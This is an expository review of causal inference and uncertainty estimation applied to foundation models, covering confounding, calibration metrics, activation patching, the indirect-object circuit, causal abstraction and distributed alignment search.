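# Causal machine learning and uncertainty estimation for interpretable and trustworthy foundation models

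## What are causal methods and uncertainty estimates meant to add?

A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then applied to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term, with early language models such as GPT-3 among its examples. Foundation models now also include models that read images alongside text and models that generate pictures or video (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*). Many products are built on a few such models, so they inherit the models' flaws. Bommasani and colleagues warned that the field lacked a clear understanding of how foundation models work and when they fail.

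Researchers use causal methods to study what produces a model's output, and uncertainty methods to estimate how likely that output is to be wrong. In a causal experiment, they change the input, the model's internal state or its training data and observe the effect. Most of the vocabulary for both kinds of method comes from older work in statistics and medicine.

### From activations to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation. The model converts each input token into a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, a feed-forward network transforms each position separately, and both add their results to a running vector. The vector at one layer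 and one position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by a matrix to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so the middle candidate above would turn up in about a quarter of runs. The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation, which makes the probability of a complete answer a product:

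p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Nothing in this loop compares the text with the world. A high product means that the wording is a likely continuation of the prompt, and likely wording is often true but can be false. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for the best cookbook by Jamie Feldman, who probably does not exist. The model gave a title that they could not find anywhere. When they asked how confident it was, it apologised and named a real book by somebody else. Both replies were fluent. The product also depends on phrasing. "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them. Measures such as semantic entropy address this problem by grouping answers by meaning.

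Fluent output gives little evidence of what caused it. A model that completes a sentence about the capital of France with "Paris" may have used a stored fact or copied a hint from earlier in the prompt, and the output is the same either way. To tell the two apart, someone has to remove the hint and run the model again.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of its causes and some noise. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) writes the general equation as V = f(PA, U), where PA stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and U for the noise. A small model of a hospital might have three equations:

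- severity = f₁(noise)
- treatment = f₂(severity, noise)
- recovery = f₃(severity, treatment, noise)

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. In the hospital model, do(treatment = yes) replaces the middle equation with "treatment = yes" and leaves the other two unchanged. A counterfactual describes what would have happened in the same case if one thing had been different. To compute one for a patient, the analyst infers that patient's noise terms from what happened, changes the treatment, and recomputes the recovery with the same noise terms.

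The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these questions in three levels. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the levels to language models, using refusal (declining a harmful request) as its running example.

| Level | A question about patients | A question about a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do patients who took the drug recover more often? | Does this activation predict refusal? |
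| Intervention | Would more patients recover if everyone took it? | Does setting this activation change how often the model refuses? |
| Counterfactual | Would this patient, who went untreated and did not recover, have recovered with the drug? | On this prompt, where the model complied, would a different activation have led to a refusal? |

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, argues that evidence from one level cannot by itself answer questions at a higher one. For example, a shop cannot tell from records of sales at its current price what customers would do if it doubled that price, however many such records it collects.

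### A drug that helps and looks harmful

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half are severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among mild cases, 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it. Among severe cases, 50% recover with it and 40% without it.

| | Recovered, treated | Recovered, untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90 of 100 | 320 of 400 |
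| Severe | 200 of 400 | 40 of 100 |
| All | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

The drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in each group, yet treated patients recover less often overall because most of them were severely ill to begin with. Severity here is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Epidemiologists call this pattern confounding by indication, which *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* defines as a situation where the reason for prescribing a drug is itself associated with the outcome.

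The remedy is to compare like with like and then weight each group by its share of the whole population. With Z for severity, X for treatment and Y for recovery, the adjustment formula is

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

This gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% for treating everyone and 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% for treating no one. The raw comparison uses the same percentages but different weights. For treatment, it weights them by the severity of the patients doctors treated, four fifths of whom were severe, instead of the severity of all patients.

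Reversals like this occur in real data. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) describes a comparison of open surgery for kidney stones with a keyhole procedure. Open surgery succeeded more often for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%), but less often overall (78% against 83%), because surgeons used it mostly for large stones. Applying the adjustment formula to the published counts gives about 83% for open surgery and 78% for the keyhole procedure, nearly the reverse of the raw figures. These adjusted rates are correct only if stone size was the sole confounder.

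The formula needs several such assumptions, which *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) sets out. Within each severity group, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to how patients would fare with or without it. Every group must contain both treated and untreated patients. One patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome, and "treatment" must mean one well-defined thing. When these assumptions hold, the effect is identifiable, meaning that the evidence and the assumptions together determine a single answer.

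The data cannot confirm the most important of these assumptions. Suppose the drug came first and caused severe illness, which occurred in 80% of those who took it and 20% of those who did not. The table of counts would be identical, but severity would then be an effect of the drug, so the raw comparison would be correct and the drug would be harmful. We can tell which reading applies only from knowledge outside the table, in this case that doctors assess severity before they prescribe. Pearl likewise notes that the assumptions in the three-variable graph behind the formula have no testable implications, so the estimate depends entirely on them.

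Counterfactual questions require still more information. Suppose a severe patient went untreated and did not recover. A perfect randomised trial would show that 50% of severe patients recover with the drug and 40% without it, but the chance that the drug would have saved this patient could still be anywhere from one in six to five in six. It is one in six if the drug never harms anyone, and five in six if the drug rescues many patients but prevents nearly as many others from recovering. A trial cannot determine where in this range the true chance lies, because it cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug at the same time.

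### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a dispute

Uncertainty research distinguishes between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for a perfectly informed model. Shorinwa and colleagues give tomorrow's temperature as an example. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Their example is the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2, which GPT-4o mini gave as 6 when it is 5.

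The usual formal version relies on entropy, a measure of spread that is zero for a certain prediction and one bit for a fair coin. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and let E denote an average over all the parameter settings that the training data leave plausible. Then

H(E[p(y | x, θ)]) = E[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ | x)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which is the spread within each plausible model's predictions, averaged over the models. The last term, the mutual information between output and parameters, is the epistemic part and measures how much the models' predictions differ. Suppose two equally plausible models answer a yes-or-no question. If both give 50/50, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives yes a probability of 1 and the other gives no a probability of 1, the total is still one bit,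 but all of it is epistemic. The averaged prediction is 50/50 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

This decomposition is hard to measure for language models because there is normally one trained model and no distribution over alternatives. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the true distribution is unavailable, and *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) that the mutual information has no tractable estimator at this scale. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that the concepts themselves are at fault. In its example of the two certain, opposed models, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement, but close to zero if it is measured, as another school does, by how many models remain plausible, because only two are left.

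They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates, computed by many different methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so each estimate adds little information to the other. Conversation also changes whether uncertainty is reducible. If someone asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, the uncertainty is irreducible given those words alone, but one follow-up question removes it.

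*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) therefore replaces the pair with three sources: ambiguity in the input, gaps in knowledge, and randomness in decoding. Kirchhof and colleagues concede that the old terms remain useful, for instance in choosing which training examples to collect, provided authors say which definition they mean. Some such distinction also helps in practice because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out, an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while a missing fact calls for a search or for handing the matter to someone else. Dividing uncertainty roughly by remedy seems more reliable than trying to quantify each part.

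### Calibration and ranking

An uncertainty score needs to be checked against results, whatever its source. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its answers at that confidence are right. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right, the gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The expected calibration error is the average of this gap across bands of confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

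Unlike calibration, AUROC measures the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a model is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence is useless for finding errors. A model that assigns 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated, because every answer it gives 98% confidence is wrong.

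*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked open geometry conjectures that it rated at least 50% likely to resolve, assigned each a probability, and then attempted them. The model was clearly overconfident. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). The expected calibration error was 0.51, and a flat forecast of 50% for every problem would have scored better on squared error. The forecasts were more useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71 and four of the nine successes among the 17 problems with the highest forecasts. This ranking result is only a rough estimate, because there were few successes and some shared a method of proof.

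The gap also appears outside research mathematics. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering by AI agents, OpenAI's model reported about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's came close to calibration in the easier condition. The most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated. Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found none in the technical reports of nine recent model releases.

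### Why combine them

Uncertainty estimates are meant to help even people who have no idea how a model works. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If only one attaches low confidence to its errors, only that model's users can tell which answers to check. Causal methods are meant to show what to change and what will happen after the change. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that explicit causal constraints let an auditor trace a violation to a particular variable, but acknowledges that foundation models mostly lack such constraints. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML and Foundation Models*, expect causal structure to ease conflicts between aims such as privacy and accuracy.

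Causal methods and uncertainty estimates might each repair a weakness in the other. A researcher can be too certain about a cause. Joshi and colleagues describe how a researcher finds that activations at some layer accurately predict refusal and concludes that the layer produces it, when an earlier layer may drive both. An error bar can also mislead if it reflects only sampling noise. With a million patients in the hospital example, the raw comparison would put the drug's effect at minus 14 points, with a margin of about 0.2, but the sign would be wrong. An estimate of uncertainty about a cause therefore has to include doubt about the assumptions as well.

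A model may report 60% confidence because the question is ambiguous, because it lacks a fact, or because a misleading passage in the prompt pulls it towards another answer. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the confidence score doesn't show which one is responsible. To separate these causes, researchers can intervene by rewording the question, supplying the fact or deleting the passage, then check which change affects the confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make a related proposal, that calibration should be used to show users when to believe an output, and methods that trace it to training examples to show them why. Their position paper has no experiments of its own, and they acknowledge that the tracing methods are less mature than the calibration metrics.

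The combination is feasible because a network is far easier to experiment on than a patient. An experimenter can run the network twice on the same input, changing one activation and holding everything else fixed, including the random draws used in sampling. The hard part is working out what the changed activation represents.

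## How can interventions show what a model computes?

A trained network already has the form of a structural causal model. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as three equations:

- H₁ = f₁(X)
- H₂ = f₂(H₁)
- Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are activations, and Y is the output. Unlike the hospital equations, the network's equations contain no noise terms, and an experimenter can observe and set every variable. Geiger, Lu and colleagues argue in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) that the challenge is to find a description much simpler than the network that still predicts how the network responds to interventions.

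### Why reading a concept out is not enough

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to look for features such as syntactic categories and sentence length. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but later layers may not use it.

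Geiger, Lu and colleagues demonstrate the gap with a tiny network that adds three numbers:

- unit 1 = x + y
- unit 2 = x + y + z
- unit 3 = z
- output = unit 2

The output gives units 1 and 3 a weight of zero, so changing their values would not affect it. Yet probes recover x + y perfectly from unit 1 and z perfectly from unit 3, which on its own would suggest that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third.

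They found a similar gap in BERT, an early Google language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could read the logical relation between the sentences' object phrases (such as "odd idea" and "idea") at nearly every location tested. But when the researchers swapped activations between inputs, only swaps at a few locations affected the answer in the way expected from that relation.

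### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures the effect on the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter records its output.
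3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run.

If the third run produces "Paris", the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome" before the softmax. The recovery score then expresses the effect as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

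recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.2 in the patched run. The recovery is (2.2 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.8, so patching this one activation closes four fifths of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. A score of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and a negative score means it pushed the model further towards "Rome".

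The choice of measure affects the result. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only candidates, the three logit differences would correspond to probabilities of 95%, 27% and 90% for "Paris", and the recovery calculated from these probabilities would be 0.92. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because probabilities can hide components that work against the right answer.

The choice of prompts matters even more, since patching can only find components that respond to the difference between them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) changes one thing at a time in the Colosseum prompt. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the components that handle the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian locates those that handle the language. Replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in "Angela Merkel is the leader of" will miss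 any component that merely makes the answer a country, because both prompts call for one.

Some earlier studies corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name. Zhang and Nanda found that in GPT-2 XL, adding noise produced a peak effect two to five times as high as substituting another landmark did. They suspect that noise puts the network into states it would not normally enter, and they recommend substitution.

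### Necessary and sufficient components

Researchers can test whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour by copying it from a clean run into a corrupted one, and whether it is necessary by copying the corrupted activation into the clean run. Ablation also tests necessity, by overwriting the activation with zeros or with its average over many inputs. The average is usually better, because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may depend on the activation's typical value.

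A component can pass one test and fail the other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that combines signals from A and B. Both signals are right in the clean run and wrong in the corrupted run.

| How C works | Copy A's clean value into the corrupted run | Copy A's corrupted value into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still wrong | The behaviour breaks |
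| C needs either A or B | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B still works |

Real models contain the second arrangement. Some attention heads do little until an experimenter disables another head, and then take over much of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this backup offset about 70% of the ablation's effect. Ablation can therefore make an important component look minor.

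Patching an activation can also be sufficient to restore the answer even if the important computation happened elsewhere, because an activation in a late layer already contains the results of earlier computation. In a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Patching the neuron alone restores the answer, but patching the head alone does not, even though the circuit cannot work without the head.

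### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into an indirect part, which passes through a chosen intermediate variable, and a direct part, which takes every other route. *PatchLens* (2026) describes activation patching as an application of this method. The prompt is the cause, the patched activation is the intermediate variable, and the logit difference is the outcome.

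Let Y(a, b) stand for the logit difference when the model reads prompt a but the chosen activation has its value from prompt b. With the numbers above:

- total effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted) = 3.0 + 1.0 = 4.0
- indirect effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted) = 2.2 + 1.0 = 3.2
- direct effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) = 3.0 − 2.2 = 0.8

The recovery score is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. This ratio depends on which run is patched. An experimenter could instead put the corrupted activation into the clean run and count the resulting drop as the indirect effect. When C needs both A and B, the measured indirect effect through A is zero if the corrupted run is patched and equals the total effect if the clean run is patched.

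An attention head may affect the output directly or by changing what a later head does, and ordinary patching mixes the two effects because it changes everything downstream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced path patching to separate them. This method passes the altered activation only along chosen routes, such as from one head straight to the output, and keeps the other heads' outputs at their original values.

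### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to study how GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

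For the patches, they used sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removed the information needed for the answer. They started at the output and worked backwards. Patching the direct route from any of three late heads to the output greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads, which they called name movers, drew mostly on the position of "Mary" and appeared to copy whatever name they found. To check this, they calculated what each head would write if it drew on only one name. That name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

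They then asked which earlier heads influence the name movers. One group makes the name movers attend less to the repeated name, and still earlier groups detect the repetition. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

Some of the classes were unexpected. Two heads consistently pushed against the right answer, and a set of backup name movers became active only when the researchers disabled the regular ones. The circuit also failed the researchers' most demanding test, so it explains most but not all of the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda used a simpler method, patching one head at a time and measuring probability or logit difference, and detected at most one of the three name movers.

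### Causal abstraction

A circuit identifies the components involved in a behaviour, but researchers still have to work out what each one computes. They can test a proposed algorithm using causal abstraction. They write the algorithm as a small causal model, match its variables to activations in the network, and check whether corresponding interventions on the causal model and the network have the same effect.

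Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain interchange interventions with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we hypothesize that the network first computes S = x + y and then adds z. For the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If we use that 9 as S in the calculation for (1, 2, 3), the hypothesized algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. To make the matching change in the network, the researcher runs it on (4, 5, 6), copies the activation thought to hold S, and inserts it into the run on (1, 2, 3). The input that receives the activation is called the base, and the input that supplies it is called the source.

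An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, but one swap can't establish it. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is three more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so swapping an activation that held any two of the numbers would also give 12. A source whose numbers differ from (1, 2, 3) by three different amounts would distinguish these possibilities.

| What the activation contributes to the output | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 5, 9) |
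|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 7 |
| x + y | 12 | 10 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 16 |

The test also shows when a model doesn't use information that a probe can find. In the tiny network described earlier, unit 1 holds x + y perfectly, but swapping its value leaves the output at 6.

A simple causal model is a perfect abstraction of a network only if it correctly predicts the network's output for every input and every matching intervention. This rarely happens with real networks, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. The best description may also change from layer to layer. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) therefore tests several partial sums at each layer of GPT-2 Small as the network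 adds three numbers.

### Distributed alignment search

The tests so far assume that a variable occupies its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this assumption can hide a correct algorithm. Their example network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

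- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose we think h₁ stores the first input. We take the base (0, 1) and copy h₁ from the source (1, 1). If h₁ does store the first input, the network should now output "true", since both inputs should count as 1. But the copied h₁ is 0.60 and the base's h₂ is 0.94. Their sum is only 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

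The hypothesis fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs. The weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, and rotating the hidden activation back gives two coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂. If we swap the first of these coordinates and then rotate by 20 degrees again, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true", as predicted.

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. For each pair of inputs, the method rotates both activations, copies a few coordinates from source to base, reverses the rotation and lets the network finish its computation. It then compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error. The changed activation is

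h_new = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base)

where the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the swapped subspace. Everything outside that subspace keeps its base value. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) accordingly describes the method as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested this method on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. For example, (A, A, B, B) is true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm first checks each pair and then compares the results. The learned subspaces matched this algorithm with an accuracy of up to 1.00, while the best match from a search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60. Accuracy for a rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed near chance (0.5).

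Two of their checks show why a high score must be interpreted carefully. In a BERT model trained on sentence pairs, they found a subspace that seemed to encode, with perfect accuracy, whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But they could split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, so the model had not yet computed the relation between them. They also applied the search to untrained networks with random weights. It failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, which suggests that a flexible enough search can find a partial match in random structure.

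Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. Their version also learns how many dimensions to use for each variable. Alpaca's task was to determine whether a price lies between two bounds, which it did correctly 85% of the time. The researchers tested four algorithms that would each solve this task perfectly.

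| Proposed algorithm | Best accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Check the lower bound, then use the result | About 0.85 or above | About 0.50 |
| Check both bounds separately, then combine the results | About 0.85 or above | About 0.50 |
| Compare the price's distance from the midpoint with half the range | About 0.72 | About 0.60 |
| Store the two bounds as a single interval | About 0.72 | About 0.60 |

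All four algorithms give the same answers, so testing ordinary behaviour could not have distinguished them. The algorithms that check boundaries scored highest in the swaps. Random rotations scored 0.60, so a score of 0.72 is only 0.12 above what an arbitrary subspace achieves. The two leading algorithms are compatible because the second includes the first's lower-bound check.

### How Llama adds months

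*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studies how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work found that language models arrange the months in a circle within their activations, which suggests that the model might count around the circle. Alternatively, it might treat August as 8, add 6, and convert 14 into February.

One study used distributed alignment search separately on months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. For the three calendar and clock tasks, swapping the starting point or the number of steps worked with over 95% accuracy just before the feed-forward network in layer 18. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and a subspace for the answer appeared with 100% accuracy. The model evidently combines the two inputs in that network, but this result alone does not show how.

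To find out, the researchers patched activations between tasks. If the model adds ordinary numbers, an activation from "6+8=" should change the answer to any month question to "February". Patching had the predicted effect in at least 40% of cases for all three tasks, and for months about as often as the model answers correctly without a patch. In the other direction, activations from month questions made the model output the predicted sum in over 60% of addition prompts, counting some answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never the name of a month. These activations also distinguished sums such as 3 and 15, which a position on a 12-month circle could not do because both correspond to March.

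The patches also helped locate errors. For month questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patches revealed the right sum (here 30) in 63% of interventions. The model often added correctly and then failed to convert the result into a month.

Within layer 18, the researchers found 28 neurons that perform most of this computation, about 0.2% of those in the feed-forward network. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that network to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 are therefore necessary for good performance and nearly sufficient when everything outside that network is intact. Groups of them track the sum in repeating cycles of 2, 5, 10 and larger numbers. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and disabling those two shifts probability towards neighbouring answers. The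 study covers one model and only questions that count forwards, and it doesn't explain how the model converts the sum into a month.

### A shared router for mental spaces

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies how models keep track of facts that hold only in some contexts. A blue cup may be green in a painting, for example, or someone may believe that it is green. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called such contexts mental spaces and proposed that language builds them all with one operation. Formal semantics treats them separately because they follow different logical rules.

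The researchers tested three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, on short texts that gave one object a different colour in each of two contexts. They used distributed alignment search to find what they call a router, a subspace that selects which context's colour the model outputs. In Qwen, swapping a learned four-dimensional subspace switched the answer to the other context's colour every time. The baseline for this result is high, since random one-dimensional swaps switched the answer in 58% of cases.

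To see whether different kinds of context share a router, they trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one kind and used it unchanged on the others. Their transfer index is 0 if the subspace works no better than a random one of the same size, and 1 if it works as well as it does on the kind of context it was trained on. They decided in advance that an index of 0.7 or more would count as a shared mechanism.

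| Model | Average transfer index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

All three averages pass the threshold, but only Pythia's is clearly above it. Sutter and colleagues warn that any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how variables may map to activations. Steele and colleagues address this by allowing only linear subspaces, and they argue that a subspace that merely fitted its training examples would be unlikely to work on other contexts.

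In a further experiment, Qwen was given the rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. Swapping one subspace always changed the colour the model reported but never changed the person it chose. Swapping another always changed the person and also changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where swapping the subspace for the reported colour also changed the person in 49% of cases.

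## How certain are causal findings about a model's insides?

Qwen's transfer index of 0.73 may be a poor estimate, because it rests on three training runs and a limited set of texts. More runs would reduce this estimation error. Even if the figure is accurate, it could fit several accounts of what the subspace does, and repeating the same experiment would not solve this identification problem.

### What each kind of evidence supports

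Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it. A probe that predicts refusal and an experiment that induces refusal have different estimands, even if researchers describe both in terms of a refusal "feature".

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An activation predicts whether the model refuses | Refusal can be read from this layer | Whether this layer produces refusal |
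| Setting the activation changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested | Whether this is *the* mechanism of refusal, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) |
| On one prompt where the model complied, a different activation leads to refusal | The change would have worked in that run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

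Which explanations researchers can tell apart depends on what they can vary. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available experiments cannot distinguish. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a direction that tracks one will also track the other, and researchers cannot tell from the data which one the direction encodes.

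The same gap affects sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Accurate reconstruction shows only that the dictionary describes the activations well, and another dictionary might do so too. It doesn't establish that the features are the model's own concepts, though researchers often treat them that way. Automatically written descriptions of the features don't establish this either, since they can score highly even on random structure.

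### When any network matches any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses only rotations of a network's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map to new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes uninformative if researchers allow every such map, because for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions, some map makes the two agree under all the swaps.

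The conditions are fairly mild:

- It must be possible to list the inputs, as it is for text.
- Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer must have some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network must have enough parts to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network must solve the task.

The map can work like a lookup table. Because every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input and split its activation into the value of the algorithm's variable and everything else. A swap then combines the value from one input with the remainder from another. Most of these combinations never occur when the network runs normally, so the map can send each one to an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The map is then carrying out the algorithm, and the network only converts the chosen activation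 into an output.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. A non-linear map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in networks with random weights, on the task of judging whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. Sutter, Minder and colleagues then studied the indirect-object task in four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest ever learn the task, but non-linear maps reached perfect accuracy in all four before the models had been trained. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most complex map scored almost perfectly in that model at every stage, while linear maps came close to perfect only once training was complete.

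The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but a researcher may not be able to learn it from limited data. One algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed at about 50% even with non-linear maps. Further experiments suggested that those maps were not powerful enough.

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to compute. If any mapping from physical to computational states is acceptable, almost any system can count as computing almost anything. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the two debates in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They argue that the best way to approach which mappings to allow is to ask which explanations generalise and predict.

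### Restricting the map

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps, as most studies do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest this when there is reason to think the model encodes the feature linearly. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find variables that the model doesn't use.

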